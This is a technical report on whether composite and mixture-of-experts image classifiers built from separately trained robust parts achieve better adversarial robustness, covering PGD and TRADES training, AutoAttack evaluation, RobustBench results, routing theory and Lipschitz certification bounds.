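# Composite networks for adversarial robustness: do separately trained robust classifiers work better in combination?

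## Adversarial training and composite classifiers

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify inputs correctly even when someone has deliberately made small changes to them. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers against a standard set of attacks, lists a normally trained network that labels 94.78% of untouched test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Researchers have greatly improved accuracy on attacked images, mostly by training a single large network on such images.

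A composite network divides classification among several networks. One network might classify a picture as an animal or a vehicle, while others distinguish cats from dogs or cars from trucks. This report focuses mainly on designs in which each network is separately trained for robustness. A fixed rule then combines their outputs, or an additional component, the router, selects which of them to use. Composite networks are usually compared with a flat network, a single network that predicts all classes at once.

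### The attacker's budget

Most of the experiments use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 600 images each. Its classes are divided into 20 predefined groups of five, such as trees, which includes oak and pine.

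To a classifier, such an image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier gives each class $k$ a score $g_k$, and correctly puts the image $x$ in class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for $x$ as any image $z$ with

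$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^{3072}.$$

So $z$ must be a valid image close to $x$ that the classifier misclassifies. We call $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure the distance $d$.

The most common choice is the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which measures only the largest change to any single value. The usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values can change at once.

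The other common choice is the ordinary Euclidean distance, $\ell_2$, with a budget of 0.5. This budget rules out moving every value by the full 8/255, which would give a distance of about 1.74, but it allows the attacker to shift one value by 127 steps if the others stay unchanged. Robustness figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same norm and budget.

How does an attacker find $z$? The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker knows the network's weights $\theta$, and can therefore compute how the loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction $f_\theta(x)$ moves away from the true label $y$, responds to each pixel value. PGD starts at the original image or at a random point inside the budget and repeats the step

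$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step shifts every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, so it needs much less computation but is a much weaker attack.

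### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around this attack. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the budget $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

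The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training minimizes the resulting loss over the weights. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images with a few PGD steps and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem shows that such updates lower the outer objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

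If PGD finds images with far lower loss than the worst possible one, the network trains only against weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

Madry et al. trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with seven PGD steps of size 2/255, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images and 45.8% of images after a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images, so adversarial training reduced accuracy on them. Madry et al. also found that robust classification requires a larger network. Small networks that learned well from ordinary images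 predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD. This matters for composites because dividing a fixed number of parameters among several networks makes each one smaller.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the price into the loss itself. They split the error under attack into natural error, from images that the network gets wrong anyway, and boundary error, from images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where a permitted change can flip the answer. Their method, TRADES, minimises a sum with one term for each:

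$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(X),Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} L(f(X), f(X'))\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The right-hand term compares the network's prediction on the clean image with its prediction on the attacked one. It does not use the true label, so it penalises any change in prediction within the budget, whether or not the clean prediction was correct.

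The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.31% accuracy on clean images and 26.53% under a 20-step PGD attack. A weight of 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robustness and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points and lost 5.3. A composite could look more robust than a flat network merely because its designers chose a higher weight, so a robustness figure is of little use without the clean accuracy.

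This kind of training is also slow because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues report that it typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

### What a robustness figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack. It matters which attack is named, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that a better one might find. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

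A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For the strongest networks, nobody has proved a lower bound close to the accuracy measured under attack.

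PGD can overestimate robustness by a wide margin. Croce and Hein traced some of its failures to the fixed step size, and others to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximizes. When a network assigns the true class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of that loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a thousand can therefore make the attack fail without changing any of the network's decisions. This is one form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model seem more robust than it is.

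Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting at $2\epsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. One of these climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs a loss that Croce and Hein designed to ignore the scale of the scores. In its basic form, with $g_c$ the score of the true class and $g_{(1)}, g_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores, that loss is

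$$\frac{\max_{k\neq c} g_k - g_c}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and checks the scores without using gradients, so masked gradients cannot interfere with it.

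Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. These modest losses suggest that the conjecture about PGD was roughly right for networks whose gradients are not masked. Other defences lost far more, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

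Even for adversarial training, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack can exceed three points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with a fast one-step method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A lead of two or three points over a flat classifier under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a composite is more robust.

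AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack tailored to the add-on cut this to 73.10%. Another model on RobustBench, which puts an extra block on top of an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made against the underlying network alone. Composites are open to the same kind of attack because an attacker can study each component network separately.

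### The best single networks

The most robust single network on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's April 2026 listing reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, at the usual budget of 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, with a depth of 94 and a width factor of 16. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (lowest known) |
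|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (2024) | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
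| ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Later papers have not clearly raised the record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model, but uses the 75.28% figure from before the adaptive attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a new output layer to the WideResNet-94-16 and reports 76.4% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy down from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang measured this with a purpose-built attack protocol, so the result is not comparable with the others.

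The leading classifiers are still trained with much the same method as in 2019, but at a larger scale. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the current recipe as the TRADES loss, ten PGD steps per batch, and millions of images generated by a diffusion model. The best network on RobustBench trained without extra images has a robust accuracy of about 58%, some 15 points below the record. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

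A composite made of ResNet-18-sized parts and trained on CIFAR-10 alone is fairly compared with a robust accuracy in the low fifties (percent). Accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100. The best single network, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained without extra images has 65.45% clean accuracy and 27.67% robust accuracy.

All of these networks give up some accuracy for their robustness. Bunzel compared RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the RobustBench models were, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. An alternative to the single network could therefore be useful if it recovered some clean accuracy at equal robustness, even if it didn't beat the robustness record.

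### How composites differ

Composites differ most in what they divide among their networks. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) divide the classes into groups. A coarse network predicts the group, and a fine network for each group separates the classes inside it. Other designers divide the types of attack, so that one member network, or expert, might specialise in maximum-norm changes and another in Euclidean ones.

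A third approach divides the full range of inputs among experts without deciding in advance what each expert is for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each of their experts is a subset of the channels in one layer rather than a whole network. A small router in each layer selects an expert for each image, and the selected experts form a pathway through the network.

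A composite network can combine its experts' outputs by hard or soft routing. Hard routing uses only the chosen expert or experts, as in the pathways of Chen and colleagues, which saves computation because the others don't run. Soft routing takes a weighted sum of all the outputs. The class-dividing design of Ma and colleagues does this by multiplying each fine network's probabilities by the probability that the coarse network gives to that group, so every network has to run on every image. Hard routing makes robustness harder to measure, because the switch between experts is abrupt and gradient-based attacks can fail where there is no gradient to follow.

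Designs also differ in whether the parts are trained separately. Ma and colleagues train each network on its own task and connect them only at the end. Chen and colleagues train the router and experts together, alternating between them, because they found that making one more robust could undo the other's robustness.

RobustBench lists several composites that mix the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one on every image, rather than dividing the task between them. One such pair reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

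### Why composition might help, and why it might not

One reason to divide the classes into groups is that some are harder to tell apart than others. Ma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that about 76% of the misclassified images were assigned to a wrong class within the right group, such as a cat labelled as a dog rather than a truck. On CIFAR-100 the share was 39%, compared with about 4% if the errors were random. A network trained only to separate similar classes might therefore separate them better. The coarse network has only two groups to tell apart on CIFAR-10.

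Separate training has practical attractions as well. Adversarial training is slow, and independent parts can train at the same time on different machines.

However, each fine network trains only on its own group's images. On CIFAR-100 that means 2,500 training images instead of 50,000, and the leaderboard suggests that robust training needs a lot of data. Size can also confound the comparison with a single network. Several networks together usually have more parameters than one, and larger networks are more robust anyway, so a composite can do better because of its size rather than its composition.

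The most serious objection is that an attacker can target the whole composite. Chen and colleagues point out that a composite with a router faces a "two-way attack", in which misleading the router into choosing the wrong expert or fooling the right expert may be enough. The wrong expert may still give the right answer if every expert covers all the classes, but not if hard routing divides the classes among the experts, because the correct class is then missing from its options. Separate training adds another weakness, since each part is trained only against perturbations aimed at that part, while an attacker with access to the whole composite can aim one perturbation at all the parts together.

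## Theory: what robust parts guarantee about the whole

When the router picks a single group and each class belongs to only one group, we can determine exactly whether a composite is robust, given that every network in it is robust at its own task. When the composite multiplies probabilities, as in the design of Ma and colleagues, it can misclassify an image even if two networks are both right about it.

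### Hard routing between disjoint groups

For an image $x'$, let $R(x')$ be the group that the router picks, and let $h_z(x')$ be the class that the fine network for group $z$ picks from within that group. The composite outputs

$$F(x') = h_{R(x')}(x').$$

Now take an image $x$ whose true class $c$ lies in group $z^*$. If the router picks any other group, the output is a class from that group, so it can't be $c$. If the router picks $z^*$, the output is right exactly when the fine network for $z^*$ is right. So for every image $x'$,

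$$F(x') = c \iff R(x') = z^* \ \text{ and } \ h_{z^*}(x') = c.$$

The composite is robust at $x$ if it classifies every $x'$ within the budget correctly. This happens if and only if the router picks the right group for every such $x'$ and that group's fine network picks the right class for every such $x'$.

The other fine networks don't matter, so on a picture of a cat, the vehicle network could be arbitrarily fragile. An attacker also gains nothing by aiming one perturbation at several parts together, because any perturbation that defeats the composite also defeats either the router or the right fine network on its own. This removes one worry about separate training, at least for this design. The "two-way attack" that Chen and colleagues describe is still possible, but it amounts to two separate attacks, and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

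It also makes the composite easy to test. A tester can attack the router and the right fine network separately, and count the image as a failure if either attack succeeds. Each is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so the abrupt switch between fine networks doesn't interfere with the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the tester needs a different loss from AutoAttack's scale-free one for the coarse network, because that loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and the coarse network has only two outputs.

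Suppose the router is robust on 80% of test images and the right fine network on 75%. If they never fail on the same image, the composite fails on 20% + 25% = 45% of the images and is robust on 55%. If the fine network fails on every image that the router fails on, the composite is robust on 75%. If the failures are statistically independent, the figure is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The composite can never be more robust than its weaker part, and it is most robust when the parts fail on the same images. By contrast, the usual advice for networks that vote is that members should fail on different images, so that the majority can correct them.

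The same arithmetic applies to a flat network, because its answer is right exactly when its top class lies in the right group and the true class outranks the others in that group. Any flat network can therefore be rewritten as a hard-routed composite whose parts share all their weights, so dividing the task does not by itself add robustness. A composite is more robust than the flat network only if its separately trained parts are more robust at the two subtasks, or if their failures on those subtasks overlap more than the flat network's do.

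An attack on hierarchical robustness succeeds only if it changes the output to a class in another group. Under hard routing, the output always belongs to the group that the router picks, so the composite's hierarchical robustness equals the coarse network's robustness, 80% in the example, regardless of the fine networks. Ma and colleagues count only attacks on images that the classifier gets right before the attack, so the fine networks affect which images are counted but not whether an attack on them succeeds. A designer who cared only about errors between groups could give the fine networks ordinary training and keep their clean accuracy.

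### Multiplying the probabilities

Under the soft routing of Ma and colleagues, the composite outputs the class with the largest product of coarse and fine probabilities. Here is what can happen with two groups of two classes:

| Class | Coarse probability of its group | Fine probability of the class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (group 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.330 |
| B (group 1) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.220 |
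| C (group 2) | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| D (group 2) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

With soft routing, a correct coarse network is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct composite. If the image belongs to class A, the coarse network ranks the right group first and the right fine network ranks the right class first, yet the composite outputs C. If the image belongs to class C instead, that output is correct even though the coarse network ranks the wrong group first.

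The exact condition has to include how confident the fine networks are. Write $g_z$ for the coarse probability of group $z$, and $m_z$ for the highest probability that its fine network gives to any class. The composite is right when the fine network for the true group $z^*$ ranks the true class first and, for every other group $z$,

$$\frac{g_{z^*}}{g_z} > \frac{m_z}{m_{z^*}}.$$

For an image of class A, the coarse network favours the right group by a ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, but the wrong group's fine network is more confident than the right group's by a ratio of 0.90/0.60, or 1.5.

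$m_z$ comes from a network that was never trained on images like this one. The vehicle network's training does not prevent it from classifying a perturbed cat as a truck with 90% confidence. An attacker can raise that confidence, which would be pointless under hard routing.

Here too, a perturbation that attacks both levels at once can succeed where attacking either level alone fails. Suppose that on the clean image the coarse probabilities are 0.70 for the right group and 0.30 for the wrong one, the right group's fine network gives the true class 0.60, and the wrong group's fine network gives its top class 0.70. The true class then wins, 0.42 to 0.21. If an attacker only shifts the coarse probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the true class still wins, 0.33 to 0.315. If the attacker only raises the wrong fine network's confidence to 0.90, the true class wins, 0.42 to 0.27. A perturbation that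 does both makes the true class lose, 0.33 to 0.405. Testing each network separately would miss this. Wang et al. (2026) report in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* that attacking a video model's components jointly made the attack much stronger, which is some evidence that such combinations matter in real mixtures.

A sufficiently confident coarse network restores a guarantee. A fine network with $n$ classes gives its top class a probability between $1/n$ and 1. Every group in CIFAR-100 has five classes, so the ratio on the right of the condition can never exceed 5. If the coarse network gives the right group more than five times the probability of any other group for every perturbation within the budget, no fine network can change which group is chosen. On CIFAR-10, the coarse probability must be above 6/7, or about 86%, for the six animals and above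 80% for the four vehicles, whereas ranking the right group first only requires a probability above 50%.

Ma and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-100 composite twice, first using only the coarse network to find perturbations and then using the whole composite. With adversarially trained parts, 29.96% of images survived the coarse-only attack and 24.40% survived the attack on the whole. With TRADES-trained parts, the gap was only half a point. Under hard routing, an ideal attack on the coarse network would be the strongest possible hierarchical attack, so one would expect soft routing to produce a gap in this direction. But the attack on the whole composite used 200 steps rather than 20, and it targeted all 95 classes outside the right group, while the coarse-only attack targeted 19 groups. Some of the gap may come from these extra steps and targets.

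A composite of this kind can switch to hard routing at test time without retraining. Its robustness would then follow from that of its parts, but it would lose the cases where a fine network's high confidence makes up for the coarse network's uncertainty.

### Experts that each cover every class

For mixtures whose experts can each output any class, there is a simple guarantee. If every expert gives the right answer at every point within the budget, the composite does too, however the attacker manipulates the router. With hard routing this is immediate, since whichever expert the router picks is right. With soft routing, let $a_i \ge 0$ be the weight of expert $i$, with the weights summing to 1, and let $f_i^{(k)}$ be its score for class $k$. The true class $c$ leads any rival $k$ by

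$$\sum_i a_i(x')\left(f_i^{(c)}(x') - f_i^{(k)}(x')\right),$$

which is positive because every bracket is positive and at least one weight is too.

This guarantee covers only the images where every expert is robust. If four experts are each robust on 90% of images, all four are robust on between 60% and 90% of images, or about 66% if they fail independently. Adding experts can only shrink the set of images covered. The share of images covered is a lower bound on the composite's robust accuracy, whereas the same kind of calculation gave the exact robust accuracy for disjoint groups. A good router can raise robust accuracy above this bound by avoiding experts where they are weak. It could even make the composite robust at an image where no single expert is, if one expert is right for some perturbations within the budget and another is right for the rest.

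A bad router can make a composite network less robust than the expert it picks for the clean image. That expert may be robust over the whole perturbation budget, but a small perturbation can make the router switch to an expert that isn't. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this can happen even when each classifier's certificates are valid and the cascade uses the first classifier that can certify its own answer.

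### Lipschitz bounds for mixtures

All of these conditions require the parts to be right at every point within the budget. One way to prove this from the clean image alone is to limit how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. Suppose the true class scores 0.7, the next-highest class scores 0.2, and each score has Lipschitz constant 1. The gap of 0.5 can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.25.

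Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, a different team from the one behind TRADES, apply this idea to a mixture $F(x) = \sum_i a_i(x) f_i(x)$ whose experts each score every class. Let $r_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of the router weight $a_i$, let $L_i$ be that of expert $i$'s score for the true class $y$, and let $M_i \le 1$ be the highest value that this score can take. Their Theorem 5.4 gives the safe distance as

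$$\epsilon = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{F^{(y)}(x) - F^{(k)}(x)}{\sum_i \left(r_i M_i + a_i(x) L_i\right)}.$$

The proof splits the change in the true class's score into two parts, one from the router and one from the experts. Perturbing the image by $\delta$ shifts each router weight by at most $r_i\|\delta\|$, and this shift multiplies a score of at most $M_i$. The perturbation also shifts each expert's score by at most $L_i\|\delta\|$, and this shift is multiplied by the weight $a_i(x)$. The sum of these bounds limits how far the true class's score can fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prediction is safe as long as this fall is smaller than the gap to the next-highest score.

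That last step is wrong, because the rival's score can rise while the true class's score falls. For example, in a mixture with one expert and two classes, the router weight is always 1. If the true class's probability starts at 0.7 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the denominator is 1, so the theorem guarantees safety up to a distance of 0.4. But the two probabilities are equal at a distance of 0.2, and at 0.3 the rival leads by 0.6 to 0.4. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Including the rival's possible rise in the denominator fixes it, but typically halves the radius.

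Their Theorem 5.5 does include the rival. It covers a "dual model", which mixes an ordinary mixture $F_S$ with a robust one $F_R$:

$$F_D(x) = (1-\alpha)\,F_S(x) + \alpha\,F_R(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The theorem builds on a lemma from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the outputs are probabilities and the attacker completely controls the ordinary model. At worst, the ordinary model gives the true class 0 and a rival 1, which sets the true class back by $1-\alpha$ in the mix. The robust model makes up for this if its own lead, multiplied by $\alpha$, is at least as large. So the mix keeps the robust model's answer wherever the robust model leads by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The lead must be 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.7$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the robust model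 must be completely certain. Bai and colleagues also show that this condition cannot be weakened without assumptions about the ordinary model.

Combining the lemma with the Lipschitz constants gives Theorem 5.5:

$$\epsilon = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{\alpha\left(F_R^{(y)}(x) - F_R^{(k)}(x)\right) + \alpha - 1}{\alpha \sum_i \left(2r_i + a_i(x)\left(L_i^{(y)} + L_i^{(k)}\right)\right)}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ only the robust mixture remains, so the radius in Theorem 5.5 should equal the one in Theorem 5.4. With $M_i = 1$ and equal constants for the two classes, it is half as large. Theorem 5.5 has the correct value, because its denominator accounts for changes in both class scores.

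The guarantee weakens quickly as the ordinary model gains weight. If the robust mixture's margin on the clean image is 0.6, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.7 cuts the certified radius by about 71%. If the margin is less than 0.43, the certified radius is zero at $\alpha = 0.7$.

These bounds give a larger radius when the experts that the router uses are robust and the router's weights change slowly. They do not require every expert to be robust, although Zhang and colleagues infer that they do. Each expert's Lipschitz constant is multiplied by its weight at the clean image, so an expert with zero weight there does not reduce the radius, however fragile it is. The proof already accounts for the router giving that expert some weight on a perturbed image, because it assumes that the expert's score could then take any value between 0 and 1.

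A bigger problem is that neither theorem covers the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with PGD and AutoAttack. Those models use top-1 routing, which sends each image only to the expert with the highest weight. At the boundary between two experts, the weights jump between 0 and 1. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the assumption behind both theorems fails. Zhang and colleagues present the wider margins they measured after joint training as support for Theorem 5.5, but wider margins would help under almost any bound of this kind.

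A Lipschitz bound could still apply to a top-1 model within a region where the router provably doesn't switch. Certified composites work on a similar principle. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) and *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certify both the choice of network and the chosen network's answer.

### When a mixture is smoother than a single network

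Bounds like these are useful only if the constants are small. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* when a mixture has a smaller Lipschitz constant than a "dense" model, which applies the same function to every input. They followed up a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which shows that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data and still have an output that changes slowly as the input changes. A mixture with hard routing can have many parameters with little extra computation per image.

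They first worked out what the router contributes. Take two experts with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ and Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The router gives the first expert weight $p$, which it computes by a softmax over the scores $\langle s_1, x\rangle$ and $\langle s_2, x\rangle$. The steepness of the mixture at $x$ is then at most

$$p\,L_1 + (1-p)\,L_2 + p(1-p)\,\left|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\right|\,\left\|s_1 - s_2\right\|.$$

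Routing adds the last term. It vanishes when $p$ is 0 or 1, since $p(1-p)$ is then zero, and also when the experts give the same output. For a given difference between the experts' outputs, it is largest at $p = 1/2$. Multiplying the router's scores by ten pushes $p$ closer to 0 or 1 away from the boundary, but makes this term ten times larger at the boundary. Hard routing is the limit as the multiplier grows.

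This is a problem for composites that divide the classes. The fine networks for animals and vehicles have no class in common, so they can't predict the same class near the boundary between them, whereas two experts that each cover all the classes can. A composite with disjoint groups therefore has to rely on a coarse network whose boundary is far from the images.

Puigcerver and colleagues then looked at the experts' own constants in a much simpler setting. The experts are linear, they fit their data by least squares, and each training example goes to a fixed expert that the attacker can't change. If the data for $E$ experts lie in $E$ mutually orthogonal subspaces, the dense model's weight vector $w^*$ is the sum of the experts' vectors $w_i^*$, and

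$$\|w^*\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \|w_i^*\|^2.$$

A linear model's Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector. If the experts' vectors are equally long, each expert's constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of $\sqrt{E}$, which is 2 for four experts and about 5.7 for 32. Each expert gives the same output on its own data as the dense model would, but it ignores perturbations in directions that matter only for other experts' data. If the router runs on the perturbed input, perturbations in those directions might change the routing, but the theorem assumes they don't.

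The advantage can also reverse. Suppose the second expert's inputs are the exact negatives of the first expert's, with the same targets. The best dense linear model then outputs zero everywhere, so changing the input has no effect on it, while each expert needs a nonzero slope to fit its own data. The general theorem covers the cases in between, and its bound weakens as the experts' data become more aligned. Real classes are unlikely to lie in orthogonal subspaces. Images of cats and dogs share fur, eyes and backgrounds, and images of animals and vehicles overlap to a lesser degree when they are photographed in similar places.

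Puigcerver and colleagues also ran experiments with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process each patch as a "token". Their mixture replaces every second feedforward layer with 32 experts and sends each token to two of them. They pre-trained all the models on JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. The table gives results without adversarial training, and its computation figures are for evaluation at the pre-training image size, 224 by 224 pixels.

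| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Computation per image | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, base size | 102 million (all) | 8.9 GFLOPs | 80.7% |
| Mixture, 32 experts | 981 million (131 million) | 12.4 GFLOPs | 82.2% |
| Dense, larger | 194 million (all) | 17.9 GFLOPs | 82.8% |

Under a 40-step PGD attack, the mixture made fewer errors than the base-size dense model over a wide range of perturbation budgets, and the larger dense model roughly matched it. The mixture still made fewer errors than the base model after adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255, which cut clean accuracy to 50.2% for the mixture and 48.3% for the base model. The same was true under a 100-step attack with an automatically adjusted step size.

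Puigcerver and colleagues describe the mixture as more robust than dense models that use the same amount of computation. But by their own figures, it needs about 39% more computation than the base model, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher, so some of its lead under attack may not come from routing. The larger dense model is a fairer comparison, and the mixture gets similar results with about 30% less computation. All the attacks relied on gradients, which the discrete choice of experts can partly hide.

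The experiments agree only loosely with the $\sqrt{E}$ result. On JFT-300M, robustness improved as the number of experts rose to 16 and then levelled off. On ImageNet, all mixtures with more than two experts were about equally robust, although in the idealised setting, going from 4 to 32 experts would shrink the constant by a factor of 2.8.

The self-adjusting attack changed up to about half of the router's expert choices in one layer, compared with about a fifth for ordinary PGD, but the mixture still outperformed the base model. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that these switches do little harm because experts on either side of a routing boundary produce similar outputs. In a composite with disjoint groups and hard routing, by contrast, any switch away from the right group is an error.

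## How a coarse network and several fine networks are trained and combined

Ma and colleagues designed their composite network for tasks where some mistakes cost more than others. If a self-driving car takes a pedestrian for a car, the result could be lethal, whereas taking a car for a bus is much less dangerous. Ordinary robust accuracy counts each as one error. Ma and colleagues therefore define a hierarchical adversarial example as a perturbed image that the classifier puts in a class outside the right group. If $z^*$ is the set of classes in the true group of $x$, it is an image $x'$ with

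$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid x') \notin z^*, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

They call their design the hierarchically adversarially robust (HAR) network.

### Choosing the groups and training the parts

The designer sets the groups before training. Ma and colleagues used animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10 and the 20 predefined groups for CIFAR-100. They also built a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100 from five groups: fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects.

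These groups only loosely separate serious mistakes from minor ones, because they follow a taxonomy rather than the harm mistakes cause. CIFAR-100 has two vehicle groups, with trains in one and streetcars in the other, so confusing a train with a streetcar counts as a serious error, but confusing a bicycle with a bus, which share a group, does not. The method works with any division of the classes, so a designer who knew how harmful each mistake was could choose better groups.

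The coarse network trains on all the images, each labelled only with its group. During adversarial training, an attack can raise this network's loss only by making another group more likely. In a flat network, many training perturbations instead push an image towards a similar class in the same group. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that classify images by comparing them with text labels. Training against attacks on individual classes left these models with poor robustness between broader categories.

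Each fine network trains only on its own group's images and has one output per class in that group. Every network uses the same defence, either adversarial training with ten PGD steps or TRADES, with perturbations that target only the network being trained. Each network is a ResNet10, a small residual network, and trains for 200 epochs (passes through its data) in batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

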